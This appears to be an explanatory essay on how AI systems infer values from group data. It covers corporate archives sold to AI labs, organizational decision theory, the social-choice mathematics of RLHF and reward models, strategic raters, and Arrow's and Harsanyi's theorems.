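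Gizmodo's *Failed Companies Are Selling Old Slack Chats and Email Archives* cites a Forbes report, published at the launch, that SimpleClosure had processed nearly 100 deals in a year, for $10,000 to $100,000 per company. Landymore's *Your Former Employer Is Selling Your Slacks and Emails to Train AI* says founders had recovered over $1 million in total. If the total was close to that figure, most payouts were near the bottom of the range. Many of the deals may have involved no messages, since at the launch SimpleClosure was already offering source code but still testing the sale of workspace data.

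By October the count had passed 150. Newsroom America's *MIT Technology Review Reports Rise of Startup Data Sales to AI Labs* (2026) gives the example of Keelan Miskell, who closed a crypto startup. He received about $25,000 for its code and expected about $15,000 more for its workspace data.

Some archives are worth much more. *Who should de-identify company data before it's sold to an AI lab* (Benami, 2026) cites a defunct company that sold 13 years of Slack messages, emails and tickets for several hundred thousand dollars. *报价30万美元！AI开始“吃”倒闭公司的聊天记录了*, from the Chinese news service 财联社 (2026), reports that the data company Mercor offered up to $300,000 for the internal records of Warmly, a startup that had just agreed to a takeover, but Warmly's founder refused.

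Google is paying $10 million for the data of Spirit Airlines, which shut down in May 2026. A bankruptcy judge approved the sale on 17 November. Smalley's *Judge signs off on sale of Spirit Airlines’ data to Google* (2026) reports that the archive holds about 100 million emails and half a billion Microsoft Teams messages. But SmarterArticles' *Your Commits Are for Sale* (2026), citing a November court filing, gives a figure of about 1.9 billion emails.

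Sellers remove some of the contents before a sale. SimpleClosure tells buyers in *Access startup native data* that it scrubs names, addresses, phone numbers, and passwords or other credentials. The Spirit sale has stricter terms, which Google accepted after the flight attendants' union objected. These terms exclude employees' medical data, drug and alcohol tests, identification documents, and safety and disciplinary records. An independent assessor will also review the data after identifying details are removed.

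### Practice tasks and rewards

Developers call their simulated workplaces "reinforcement learning gyms" because an agent receives a reward there for doing a task well. According to TechSpot, they want data that shows how decisions unfold inside organizations. For example, an archive might contain a ticket about an employee who can't log in to a website, a Slack thread in which engineers discuss the cause, an email with the solution, and their code change. A developer can recreate the fault and ask an agent to fix it.

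Archives supply tasks and settings for training agents. It is not public whether developers also reward agents for doing what the staff did, and that choice greatly affects what the agents learn. For example, an agent might have to fix an employee's login. If its reward depends only on whether the employee can log in at the end, it can succeed with a method that nobody at the company tried. An agent rewarded for following the engineers closely will learn their habits and shortcuts as well as the company's priorities.

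A program can check a login but can't easily check whether an angry customer deserved a refund. The reply a real employee sent would be a convenient standard for such cases, so developers have the most reason to reward imitating employees in the tasks that depend most on values.

Even a gym that never rewards imitation reflects the company's mix of work. If the company's staff opened 900 tickets about sales software and 100 about product safety, an agent that worked through all of them would practise sales software problems nine times as often as safety problems. Nobody can yet say how much this matters in practice. According to Newsroom America, MIT Technology Review noted in October that no company had released tests comparing real workplace data with the alternatives.

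### The firm as a coalition

In *Administrative Behavior* (1947), the political scientist and economist Herbert Simon treated a decision as a conclusion drawn from premises. Some premises are factual and others are about goals, and an organization supplies many of both kinds. For example, a manager sets the sales target, a handbook lists who may approve a refund, and another department provides the forecast.

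Suppose Omar, who works in customer support, refuses a refund on day 31 because company policy allows 30 days. His message shows that he applied the policy, but not whether he thought the customer deserved the money. He would probably have approved the refund if the limit had been 60 days. An observer who wants to infer Omar's own values has to separate the premises he brought to the job from those the company supplied.

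The company's policies may not express one set of values either. James March argued in *The Business Firm as a Political Coalition* (1962) that a firm's goals come out of bargaining among people who want different things, including managers, workers, investors, suppliers and customers. In *A Behavioral Theory of the Firm* (1963), Richard Cyert and March explained how such a coalition can keep working without settling its conflicts. It sets an acceptable level for each goal instead of weighing the goals against one another, lets each department pursue its own goals, and attends to conflicting goals at different times. Spare resources, which Cyert and March call organizational slack, also help reduce conflict because there is enough to satisfy most members.

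For example, a maker of electric scooters divides 100 days of engineers' time each quarter between new features, which raise sales, and safety checks. In the first quarter, sales are below target, so it spends 80 days on features and 20 on safety. In the second, customers report battery fires, so it reverses the split. In both quarters, the sales director wants 80 days for features and the safety manager wants 80 for safety.

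An observer using a single-chooser reading might assume that the company maximises

$$w \ln f + (1-w)\ln(100-f),$$

where $f$ is the number of days spent on features and $w$ is the weight on sales. The best choice is $f = 100w$. The observer would infer a weight of 0.8 from the first quarter and 0.2 from the second, as if the company had reversed its values in three months. Fitting one weight to both quarters gives 0.5. An agent that learned this weight would divide the days evenly every quarter, which the company never did and neither manager wanted. It would also spend 30 fewer days on safety than the company did when batteries were catching fire.

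A more careful observer would let the weight depend on circumstances. One person who always worked on whatever was going worst would also alternate, so alternation alone is not evidence of a coalition. A better test is a quarter in which both goals are in trouble. Suppose reports of poor sales and of battery fires both arrive before the company divides the days. A single chooser who had read both reports would make the same division whichever came first. A company that attends to goals in turn might give 80 days to the first problem reported and leave the other until next quarter. An observer could use dated messages and tickets to check whether the order mattered, but could not do so with only a list of quarterly budgets.

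### Bankers reminded of their job

A position can also change how its holder behaves when no rule requires the change. In *Business culture and dishonesty in the banking industry* (2014), Alain Cohn, Ernst Fehr and Michel Maréchal tested this with 128 employees of a large international bank. They asked some about their work and the others about everyday matters, such as how much television they watched. Everyone then tossed a coin ten times in private and reported the results online, with about $20 at stake on each toss.

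The researchers could not see any individual's tosses, but honest reports should average 50 percent wins. Employees who had answered questions about everyday life reported 51.6 percent. Those who had just thought about their job reported 58.2 percent. If they reported every real win truthfully, they reported about 16 percent of their losing tosses as wins. People from other industries did not become less honest when the researchers reminded them of their jobs.

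Zoe Rahwan, Erez Yoeli and Barbara Fasolo repeated the experiment with almost 1,300 people, including bank employees in the Middle East and the Asia-Pacific region. In *Heterogeneity in banker culture and its influence on dishonesty* (2019), they reported that reminding these bankers of their profession did not significantly increase dishonesty. Cohn and colleagues replied that banks with worse cultures may be less willing to take part in such a study.

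The later study is much larger, and the original result came from one bank. The two results are compatible if cultures differ between banks, but then an estimate from one bank can't be used to correct another bank's archive for the effect of working there. An observer would need evidence of how that company's employees behaved outside their roles, which a work archive rarely contains.

### Groups of eight and the lives of mice

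Sharing a decision can change what people do even when each of them cares as much as before. Armin Falk, Thomas Neuber and Nora Szech studied this in *Diffusion of Being Pivotal and Immoral Outcomes* (2020). In the individual version, a participant could either receive €10 and have a surplus laboratory mouse killed, or give up the money and save the mouse. In the group version, eight people decided at the same time about eight such mice. Each person who agreed to the killing received €10, and all eight mice died if at least one person agreed.

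About 46 percent agreed when they decided alone, compared with about 59 percent in groups of eight. Falk and colleagues found that people's beliefs about whether their own choice would affect the outcome were a main reason for the difference. One member of a group can save the mice only if the other seven all refuse. If each of those seven independently has a 59 percent chance of agreeing, the probability that they all refuse is $0.41^7$, or about 1 in 500.

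Suppose a participant thinks a mouse's life is worth €12. She refuses the €10 when she decides alone. In the group, taking the money adds an expected loss of only about 19 cents ($8 \times 12 \times 0.41^7$), so she takes it if she cares only about outcomes. Her concern for mice is the same in both cases. But about 41 percent of the group members refused, even though refusing almost never saved a mouse. Many of them may have wanted no part in the killing, whatever the others did.

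The group's rule distorts the record far more than this change in behaviour does. If 59 percent of people agree independently, at least one member would agree in 99.9 percent of groups of eight. If people behaved as they did alone, the figure would still be 99.3 percent. Someone who saw only whether the mice died would conclude that groups nearly always prefer the money.

Individual messages are better evidence than outcomes, but they need to be interpreted just as carefully. An employee who writes "fine by me" in a thread about an early launch may expect the launch to go ahead whatever she writes. An observer needs to know who could have stopped the launch and what she believed about the others to interpret her approval correctly.

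### Gaps in the archive

Many of the reasons for a company's decisions never appear in its message archive. The scooter company's managers may have agreed over lunch to put safety first, so that the archive contains only a message announcing the new plan. Coworkers also leave out what they all know, such as which customer the founder will never refuse. Staff who suspect a manager may read their messages have reason to be careful, as members of the Federal Reserve's committee did once they knew their words would become public.

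Archives from closed companies also don't show what surviving companies did. Landymore asks whether a company that went out of business is a good source of lessons on how to succeed in business. Suppose 60 percent of failed startups skipped safety tests before a launch. If only 20 percent of survivors did the same, skipping the tests may have contributed to the failures. If 60 percent of survivors did too, it probably made little difference. The failed companies' archives would be identical in both cases, so an agent that learned to match their staff would skip the tests either way.

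Messages from a company's final months may be especially unrepresentative. A company that is running out of money has lost the spare resources that kept its members satisfied, so its messages may show sharper conflicts and more desperate choices than those of a healthy company with the same people.

This gap may shrink if more working companies sell their files. Brokers are already offering companies $350,000 to $1.8 million, according to Newsroom America's *WIRED Reports Data Brokers Pitching Corporate Files to AI Labs* (2026).

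Removing sensitive records can skew the remaining data. *Google gets approval to buy Spirit Airlines data for AI training* (Broderick, 2026) reports that the deal excludes employees' safety and disciplinary records but includes data on bookings, frequent flyers and transactions. The exclusion protects staff, but a model trained on such data could learn more about how an airline sells tickets than about how it responds to unsafe conduct.

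### Names and pseudonyms

Suppose Nadia works in sales at the scooter company and urges her colleagues to launch a new model this week. Three months later she moves to the safety team and asks for a delay. Following her across both teams gives evidence that her role affects what she asks for, much as regrouping the simulated chefs helped separate their own rewards from their altruism. The battery fires could also explain the change, so it would help to know whether her former sales colleagues changed their position too.

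Whether an observer can do this depends on what replaces her name.

| Replacement | Can follow Nadia within a team | Can follow her across teams |
|---|---|---|
| The same label for everyone, such as "PERSON" | No | No |
| A different pseudonym in each team's files | Yes | No |
| One pseudonym in all files | Yes | Yes |

With the first two methods, the record is equally consistent with two people who have opposite values and one person who changed jobs. The method in the first row is fairly common in software. *PII Data Anonymization*, from Spoke.ai, describes replacing each personal detail with its type before a language model summarises a conversation. This keeps the summary readable but can give different people the same label. Job titles or writing style may still sometimes identify a person, particularly in a small company with only one safety manager.

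Pseudonyms are hard to keep consistent because, as Benami points out, one employee may appear under a name, a nickname, an email alias and an employee number. Benami's employer, Tonic.ai, sells software that links these to one invented identity. *PrivacyBench, the open benchmark for end-to-end de-identification*, by Tonic.ai's head of AI, Ferrara, compares that software with six systems built on language models. The test used invented archives from 21 workplaces, including characters who shared a name.

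Tonic.ai's system found 96.4 percent of the personal details and replaced 94.3 percent of those coherently, so it handled about 91 percent correctly. The next best system, which used GPT-6 Astra, managed about 81 percent. Missed details threaten people's privacy, and replacements that confuse who is who mislead anyone studying the staff. If the software gives Nadia a new identity when she changes teams, a change in her views will look like a disagreement between two people. If it merges her with another Nadia, two people with steady but different views can look like one person who keeps changing her mind.

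SimpleClosure tells buyers that it scrubs names, but it doesn't say there whether it replaces them with consistent pseudonyms. Buyers have a commercial reason to want such pseudonyms, since experts told Law360, in *Spirit's Ch. 11 Sale Offers AI New Data, With Privacy Concerns*, that the airline's data may be less useful if too much personal information is removed.

But linking all of Nadia's messages makes it easier to work out who she is. One pseudonym could connect her job application, years of conversations and the note announcing her departure. Google has promised not to try to re-identify Spirit's staff, but Arjun Bhatnagar, who runs the privacy company Cloaked, told Smalley that somebody always finds a way to connect the data points when a dataset spreads. A seller could lower the risk by leaving out personnel files and private conversations, and keeping consistent pseudonyms and job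 titles only in discussions of work decisions.

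## Raters who train chatbots

Developers pay people to compare chatbot responses, then train chatbots to give the kind of response those people pick. Developers collect these ratings to teach an AI system what people prefer, unlike a closed company's old messages, which had no such purpose. But raters disagree with one another, and like the company's staff, they work under someone else's instructions.

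### From comparisons to a chatbot

The usual method is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). A rater sees a prompt and two responses and picks the better one. The developer pools everyone's picks and fits a reward model, a neural network that scores any response to any prompt. It uses the same Bradley–Terry formula as the library committee example. Training adjusts the scores $r$ so that the sum of

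$$\ln\left(1 + e^{-(r_{\text{chosen}} - r_{\text{rejected}})}\right)$$

over all comparisons is as small as possible. A comparison adds 0.69 to the sum if the two responses have equal scores, 0.13 if the chosen one is 2 points ahead, and 2.13 if it is 2 points behind. Nothing in the formula identifies the rater, so two people who disagree look like one person who can't decide.

The developer then trains the chatbot to get high scores without straying too far from its original behaviour. Halpern and colleagues explain that the best compromise is to multiply each response's original probability by $e^{tr}$, where $r$ is its score and $t$ sets how strongly training favours high scores, and then rescale the results so they add up to 1. A related method, direct preference optimization (DPO), trains the chatbot on the comparisons without a separate reward model.

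AI graders now do some of this work. In Constitutional AI, which Anthropic developed, a language model compares responses using a short list of written principles. *What Do People Actually Want From AI?* (Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale, 2026) reports that most developers still depend heavily on human feedback, and that developers disclose so little about the process that outsiders can't tell how much of the grading people still do. Written principles don't remove disagreement. Halpern and colleagues point out that somebody has to combine different views to write the list, and somebody has to use discretion when two principles conflict.

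### Sixty raters against forty

Suppose 100 raters compare three responses, A, B and C, in every pairing. Sixty rank A first, then B, then C. The other forty rank B first, then C, then A. A beats both B and C by 60 to 40. But B beats C by 100 to 0, so B wins 140 comparisons in total, against 120 for A and 40 for C.

The reward model gives its highest score to B. If A's score is 0, the best fit is 0.31 for B and −1.24 for C.

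| Contest | Raters' choices | Reward model's prediction |
|---|---|---|
| A against B | 60% choose A | 42% choose A |
| A against C | 60% choose A | 78% choose A |
| B against C | 100% choose B | 82% choose B |

No three scores can fit all three contests, and the best compromise gives B a higher score than A, although A wins the contest between them. Training then magnifies the small gap between their scores. If the chatbot originally gave each response a third of the time and $t$ is 5, it ends up giving B 82 percent of the time and A 18 percent.

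Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, proved a general version of this result. If the reward model's input leaves out something that affects the ratings, such as who the rater is, the model ranks responses by their share of wins, or Borda count, as it did for the library committee's options. The proof assumes unlimited ratings, pairs drawn uniformly at random, and a model that can give each response any score.

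Real training meets these conditions only roughly, and the choice of pairs can matter a lot. If C makes up less than a fifth of the pool from which the developer draws responses to compare, A gets the highest score, even though the raters' preferences haven't changed. In *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences*, Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues (2025) estimated how much each political group valued each answer to 1,519 questions from Pew Research Center surveys. Changing how often each answer appeared in comparisons could alter the Borda ranking for 306 questions and the top answer for 136.

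Real reward models can't set each response's score independently, because one network produces all the scores. Halpern and colleagues describe a proof that a model that adds up weighted features can rank one response above a second even when every rater prefers the second.

Many developers also replace the ratings of each pair with the majority's choice before they fit the model. According to Halpern and colleagues, the model then ranks responses by how many pairwise comparisons they win, which puts A first. This seemingly routine data cleaning can therefore determine which group of raters prevails.

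B could still be the right winner, because nobody ranks it last, whereas forty raters rank A last. The Borda count favours responses that most people find acceptable, though its critics object that these can be bland. Whether A or B is better for the raters overall depends on how strongly they feel, which their rankings don't show.

### What comparisons leave out

Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a chatbot that advises students on applying to college. Its developer asks users whether they want to see information about Pell Grants, which help low-income students pay for college. Suppose 80 of every 100 users are well off and lose 1 point each by reading about the grants, while the other 20 gain 50 points each. Showing the information would produce a net gain of 920 points, but users would rate it down 80 to 20.

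Pooled comparisons rank responses by their average value if the differences between raters are random and follow the same pattern for every response. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that otherwise no method can always recover this ranking from anonymous comparisons. They also caution that giving full weight to the most extreme preferences could be dangerous.

Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, measured how much value pooling can lose. They define a method's distortion as the worst-case ratio of the best possible policy's average value to the average value of the policy the method produces. A distortion of 2 means users could get half of the achievable average value. In their model, each user assigns each response a value between 0 and 1 and chooses between responses according to the Bradley–Terry formula, with those values multiplied by $\beta$, so a higher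 $\beta$ means fewer errors.

If each user makes one comparison and there are many possible responses, every method has a distortion of at least about

$$\frac{\beta}{2}\cdot\frac{1+e^{-\beta}}{1-e^{-\beta}}$$

for some population. To see why, suppose $\beta$ is 5 and about 2.5 percent of users value one special response at 1 and all others at 0. The remaining users value the special response at 0 and all others at 0.01. The keen minority picks the special response 99 percent of the time, and the nearly indifferent majority rejects it 51 percent of the time. These effects cancel out, so every contest between any two responses ends in a tie. Nothing in the ratings picks out the special response, although its average value is about 2.5 times that of any other.

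Nash learning from human feedback (NLHF) achieves this lower bound. It replaces scoring with a search for a mixture of responses that wins, on average, at least half of its comparisons against any other mixture. For the sixty and forty raters, it always gives A. If the majority's preferences form a cycle, NLHF varies its responses.

| $\beta$ | Chance of picking a response worth 1 over one worth 0 | Worst distortion with NLHF | Upper limit with RLHF |
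|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 73% | 1.08 | 1.17 |
| 5 | 99.3% | 2.53 | 6.42 |
| 10 | 99.995% | 5.00 | 25.00 |

More accurate raters make the possible loss larger, because a rater who never makes errors reveals only which response is better, not by how much. A rater who sometimes picks the worse of two similar responses also reveals that the difference is small to them.

For large $\beta$, RLHF's worst-case distortion is at least about $\beta$, twice that of NLHF. But NLHF is not better for every population. If the sixty raters barely prefer A to B and the forty strongly prefer B, RLHF's choice of B gives a higher average.

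The limits for RLHF in the table also assume that the chatbot can move any distance from its original behaviour. When it has to stay close, RLHF's distortion can grow exponentially with $\beta$, while NLHF's limit stays the same. In Gölz and colleagues' example, raters nearly always compare two responses with a popular third one that the chatbot can hardly ever produce. A tiny minority loves one of the two, which gives that response the higher score. The majority mildly prefers the other, but this barely affects the scores because so few comparisons are directly between the two. The chatbot then learns to give the response that only the minority prefers.

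The same arithmetic affects Chatbot Arena, a public leaderboard that fits Bradley–Terry scores to users' votes on anonymous chatbots. Gölz and colleagues point out that its top-ranked chatbot could serve the average user much worse than a lower-ranked one.

### How disagreement changes the scores

Shirali and colleagues show how differences between raters push a reward model away from the average. In their example, three groups of equal size value summaries of different lengths as follows.

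| | Short | Medium | Long |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group 1 | 0 | 1 | 4 |
| Group 2 | 4 | 1 | 0 |
| Group 3 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Average | 1.33 | 1 | 1.33 |

Medium has the lowest average but wins slightly more than half of its comparisons, 50.3 percent, against either alternative. If everyone held the average values, it would win only 42 percent. Let $\Delta$ be how much more a rater values one response than another, and $\bar\Delta$ its average over all raters. The share of raters who choose the first response is then approximately

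$$\sigma(\bar\Delta) + \tfrac{1}{2}\,\sigma''(\bar\Delta)\,\mathrm{Var}(\Delta),$$

where $\sigma''$ is the second derivative of $\sigma$. Standard methods leave out the second term, which pulls the result towards an even split when raters disagree. For the summaries, including it raises the predicted share for medium from 42 to 49 percent, which accounts for most of the error.

Standard statistical methods can't estimate the variance from anonymous ratings. Suppose a pair of responses splits the raters evenly. Every rater might be indifferent, or half might always choose the first response and half the second. If each rater judges the pair twice, a quarter of them will choose the first response both times if they're indifferent, and half will if they're divided. To tell the difference, the developer only needs to link two ratings by the same person, without knowing who the person is, just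 as a consistent pseudonym was enough to follow Nadia between teams.

Halpern and colleagues describe results showing that, under some conditions on how preferences are structured, two comparisons per rater are enough to reveal the whole range of preferences in the population. How long a rater takes to answer can also indicate how strongly they feel.

### The cost of modelling disagreement

The problem remains hard even when a developer collects a rating from every type of user for every pair of responses, a case Shirali and colleagues also studied. They found a way to train a chatbot directly on these ratings that gives the best average result, but it uses only the pairs on which every type agrees. They prove that with more than three types, any direct method of this kind must discard the other pairs. If three types each chose at random, they would all agree on a quarter of pairs, so the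 developer would pay for 12 ratings, on average, for each usable comparison.

In an experiment with three simulated types of user, this approach raised a reward model's agreement with the true average from 89.6 to 93.9 percent. However, the researchers kept drawing ratings for each pair until all three types agreed, so the experiment shows that the method works with enough ratings but doesn't show that it makes better use of a fixed number of them. The alternative is to train a separate reward model for each type and average their scores, which uses all the ratings but requires more training and storage.

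Siththaranjan and colleagues propose distributional preference learning, which estimates a range of scores for each response instead of a single number. They tested it on an Anthropic dataset in which raters judged half of the comparisons by helpfulness and half by harmlessness, but they did not tell the model which standard applied to each comparison. They also gave the model pairs of responses to "jailbreak" prompts, which try to trick a chatbot into giving harmful answers. A standard reward model preferred the harmful response in 25 percent of cases. A version of the new method that judged each response by the bottom of its range did so in 13 percent. It agreed with raters about helpfulness slightly less often than the standard model, 66 percent of the time instead of 68.

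Judging responses cautiously, by the bottom of their range of values, can hurt minorities. Information about Pell Grants has a wide range because it helps some users a lot and slightly annoys the rest. Judging it only by its worst outcome would exclude it, as the simple majority did.

Another approach gives different people different responses. In *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment*, Brodkey, Tamez and Roth (2026) developed a method that works for many groups at once, even when they overlap. Their method trains one policy, while training a separate policy for each combination of 10 overlapping groups could require over 1,000. They tested it on people's ratings of four coffees, using one simulated comparison per person. The average distortion for the worst-served group was 1.08, compared with 1.28 for NLHF.

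Their method requires data on which groups each person belongs to, both in training and in use, so users have to give up some privacy. To get the same precision for a group that makes up 1 percent of users as for the whole population, the developer also needs about 100 times as many comparisons. And the developer can't use separate responses to settle decisions that affect several people at once. Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues (2026) study such decisions, including who should receive a donated kidney, in *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment*.

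### Raters who misreport

A rater who knows how the developer combines ratings may be able to get a result they prefer by lying. Sixty raters like A best, but A loses to B under the Borda count. If 21 of the sixty claim to prefer C to B, B's total falls from 140 to 119, and A wins with 120. The record then shows 21 people preferring C to B, although nobody does.

Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues (2025), in *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, show that one such rater can make the policy learned by an existing method almost arbitrarily bad for the group. A method is strategyproof if no rater can gain by misreporting. Kleine Buening and colleagues prove that with $k$ raters, any strategyproof method can end up with only $1/k$ of the achievable average value. Their proof treats training as an election and relies on a classic theorem that a voting rule nobody can manipulate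 must either always follow one particular voter or choose between two fixed options. Both kinds of rule can serve nearly everyone badly.

Their own method estimates each rater's preferences separately and takes the median for each feature of the chatbot's responses. It is nearly strategyproof under stronger assumptions, including that the chatbot can adjust each feature independently. Suppose three raters put weights of 1, 2 and 9 on brevity. If the third claims a weight of 90, the average rises from 4 to 31, while the median stays at 2. But the median is also 2 when the third rater is honest, so the method gives no extra weight to strong preferences that are real. It also needs enough varied ratings from each person to estimate their preferences.

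Wojtowicz and colleagues study a simpler case in which the AI system always chooses between two options and raters can only vote for one or the other. If votes on one question don't affect the others, nobody gains by voting against their own preference. The 21 raters could gain because their votes on B and C affected the contest between A and B.

Most paid raters probably care more about their pay than about how the chatbot behaves. Manyika, Wooldridge and Gan, in *Mechanism Design for Alignment via Human Feedback*, therefore model raters as choosing both how much effort to make and whether to tell the truth. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) describes payment schemes that encourage honest answers even when nobody can check them against a correct one. If a developer simply paid raters for agreeing with the majority, raters with unusual tastes would have a reason to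 hide those tastes.

### Rating as a job

In a 2022 paper on InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT, OpenAI said the model reflected the preferences of the hired raters, the OpenAI researchers who wrote their instructions, and the customers who supplied prompts. According to Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale, the raters had to consider whether responses were helpful, honest and harmless, and training then reduced their judgments to a single score.

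Developers still make these choices. Sarkar and Faik (2026) list some of them in *Structural transparency of societal AI alignment through Institutional Logics*, including the raters' backgrounds and expertise, their pay, the guidelines they follow, what happens when they disagree, and which steps to automate. Sarkar and Faik also distinguish prescriptive rating, in which raters apply a narrow set of principles somewhat as a jury does, from descriptive rating, in which raters give their own views.

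Guidelines are a role constraint, and they can reverse what a rating seems to show. Suppose a rater, Priya, values playful responses 1 point more than formal ones. Without guidelines, she would pick the playful one 73 percent of the time. If the guidelines favour formal responses and following them is worth 2 points to her, she picks the formal one 73 percent of the time. The reward model then learns that she dislikes playfulness as much as she actually likes it. Comparing her with other raters won't reveal this if they all follow the same guidelines, just as watching Cleo with new partners couldn't reveal that the kitchen's manager had told her to hand over tomatoes.

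Raters for the Anthropic dataset worked under two sets of instructions, so the data give some idea of how much instructions matter. Siththaranjan and colleagues trained a standard reward model on each part of the data and another on both parts together.

| Raters' instructions | Preferred the harmful response to a jailbreak prompt | Agreed with raters about helpfulness |
|---|---|---|
| Choose the more helpful and honest response | 52.4% | 72.6% |
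| Choose the more harmless response | 3.7% | 49.5% |
| Both parts of the data together | 25.1% | 68.2% |

The difference is very large, but the two parts of the data contain different comparisons, so the instructions may not explain all of it. A better test would randomly assign raters to different guidelines and show them the same responses.

Removing inconsistent raters also changes the results. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, argue that people often answer questions on which they have no settled view. When they removed the least consistent raters from existing data, the majority verdict on harmfulness flipped for 18.6 percent of prompts. Average ratings moved by about 13 points on a 100-point scale. Removing these raters may give a developer more stable answers, but it also changes which values the chatbot learns, because the inconsistency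 leaned in a particular direction.

Consistency checks can miss differences in how raters interpret the same word. One rater may take "helpful" to mean informative, while another takes it to mean emotionally supportive. Ghafouri and colleagues point out that each of them could answer perfectly consistently. If the developer mistakes the difference for a clash of values, it might build a personalised chatbot when clearer guidelines would have been enough.

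### Guidelines as a standard

A developer could reply that guidelines are supposed to override raters' tastes. Judges apply laws they would not have voted for, and a court would not be better if they ruled as they privately wanted. Hired raters have no special right to decide how a chatbot should answer someone who asks about a dangerous drug dose. Guidelines can draw on medical expertise, and outsiders can criticise them if the developer publishes them. Shirali and colleagues also accept that a single standard may be better than following individual preferences when truth or safety matters more.

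This is a good defence of using guidelines, but it changes what the ratings are evidence of. When Priya marks down a playful response to follow a rule, her rating shows what the rule requires. A developer who defends the ratings this way can't also present them as a record of what people prefer.

The defence also depends on who had a say in the guidelines. Bachmann, Boehmer and colleagues (2026) argue in *AI of the People, by the People, for the People* that a legitimate set of labelled data must take account of the people it affects, most of whom never rate anything. These people may have views on which labels to use, how to collect them and which sources to trust.

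Even widely supported guidelines leave a lot to interpretation. Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale analysed what 1,500 people in 75 countries said they wanted from AI systems. Truthfulness was the most common request, at 49 percent, while most other values were each below 25 percent. But some of the people who asked for truthfulness wanted claims with sources, some wanted expert opinion, and some wanted the system to express unpopular views. A developer can choose between these meanings for everyone, for example by instructing raters to look for sources. If the developer only instructs raters to prefer truthful responses, they have to choose a meaning themselves, and the reward model pools their choices.

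## Which values an AI should serve when its evidence comes from a group

The library committee wants an AI system to help it spend its next grant. Even if the system's developers had every vote and message and knew exactly what each member wants, they might still not know what the system should aim for, because a description of a group's values doesn't settle which of them an AI ought to serve. Much of the disagreement between the main proposals is about whether the system should give each member as much influence as they had in the past or change the balance of power.

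### Copying the group's decisions

The simplest target for the AI is to do what the committee would have done. This requires the least inference from the data, because the AI only has to match the group's behaviour, not separate what the members want from how they choose. Copying also preserves the committee's authority. If the town appointed the committee to spend the money, nobody has agreed to let a developer overrule it based on a theory of the members' welfare.

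However, a copy preserves whatever produced the decisions, such as an agenda that favoured the chair or, at St George's, prejudice against applicants with foreign names. It also gives little guidance in new circumstances. If the committee has bought books from one supplier for ten years and the supplier closes, the choice of a new one depends on whether the members liked the low prices or the fast delivery.

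A developer could limit copying to routine decisions and refer everything else to the committee. That would handle the case of the closed supplier, but the system could still copy prejudice, since the applications at St George's were routine. Somebody has to examine the policy before a system copies it, using a standard that doesn't come from the past decisions.

### The committee as an agent

In *The Corporation as a Moral Person* (1979), the philosopher Peter French argued that a company can have intentions of its own. Its internal decision structure, which includes an organisation chart and rules for reaching decisions, turns what individuals do into something the company does for its own reasons.

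Christian List and Philip Pettit argue in *Group Agency* (2011) that to act consistently, a group must sometimes take a position that most of its members reject. Suppose a majority of the library committee votes in January to open in the evening, and a different majority votes in March to have staff present whenever the library is open. In June, two of the three members oppose hiring evening staff, one because they never wanted to open in the evening and the other because they don't think staff need to be there. Each member is consistent, like the judges in the contract case, but the committee can keep its commitments only by hiring evening staff, which most of its members oppose.

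A system that served the committee as an agent in its own right would plan for the evening staff. Employees, suppliers and donors rely on the committee's commitments, and a system that followed each new majority would keep breaking them.

The philosopher John Danley objected that a company cannot intend anything, because only beings with minds can. Other critics doubt that companies make decisions the way their organizational charts describe, which matters to anyone training a system on official minutes. Schackermann (2008), in *A Kantian approach to moral corporate agency*, defends French's view against several objections. List and Pettit would answer Danley that a group doesn't need a human kind of mind to intend something, as long as it reliably forms goals and acts on them.

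But even if the committee is an agent, that doesn't mean anyone should serve it. List and Pettit themselves hold that what happens to a group matters only because of its effects on individuals. If the committee's commitments harm the library's readers, the mere fact that the committee holds them gives the system no reason to side with it.

### Arrow's theorem and the committee's ranking

The system could instead serve the members by combining their preferences. In 1951 Kenneth Arrow set out conditions that a rule for combining rankings should meet:

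- It produces a complete and consistent group ranking, whatever rankings the members have.
- If every member prefers one option to another, so does the group.
- The group's ranking of two options depends only on how the members rank those two.
- No member is a dictator, whose preferences always prevail.

With three or more options, no rule meets all four conditions, and the library committee's rankings show why. The treasurer ranks longer hours first, then books, then the children's room. The librarian ranks books first, then the room, then hours, and the chair ranks the room first, then hours, then books.

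Suppose the treasurer and the librarian can outvote the chair whenever they agree. Both prefer books to the room, so the group must rank books above the room. If it ranks longer hours above the room, the treasurer prevails over both other members, who prefer the room to hours. Otherwise, hours must rank below books, and the librarian prevails over both others, who prefer hours to books.

Either way, one member has beaten the other two on some pair of options. By the third condition, that member will prevail on the same pair whenever the other two oppose them on it, regardless of how anyone ranks the remaining option. A similar argument extends this power to every pair. The full proof starts with all the members, who prevail when they agree. It then repeatedly splits the prevailing group until only one person, the dictator, is left.

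A developer therefore has to give up one of the conditions. Majority voting does not guarantee consistency, and the Borda count does not satisfy the third condition.

### Harsanyi's weighted sum

John Harsanyi avoided Arrow's result in 1955 by using more information than rankings. His theorem assumes that people value a gamble by its average utility, that the group does too, and that the group is indifferent between two gambles if every member is. The group's utility must then be a weighted sum of the members' utilities.

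Suppose a committee has only two members, the treasurer and the librarian. Longer hours are worth 1 to the treasurer and 0 to the librarian, books are worth 0 and 1, and doing nothing is worth 0 to both and to the group. A mixed plan is worth 0.5 to each. A coin toss between hours and books also has an average value of 0.5 for each, so both members are indifferent between the toss and the mixed plan. The group must then be indifferent as well. Since the group values the toss at the average of its values for hours and books, it must value the mixed plan at that average too. The same reasoning works for every other mixture, which leaves only

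$$W = w_T u_T + w_L u_L,$$

where $w_T$ is the group's value for hours and $w_L$ its value for books. Nothing in the argument determines these two numbers.

Even "equal weights" has no fixed meaning here, because choices between gambles reveal a person's utility only up to its scale. Multiplying all the treasurer's utilities by 10 and dividing $w_T$ by 10 would leave the group's choices the same. To count the members equally, a developer has to compare how much a change matters to one person with how much it matters to another, which is an ethical judgement as well as a measurement.

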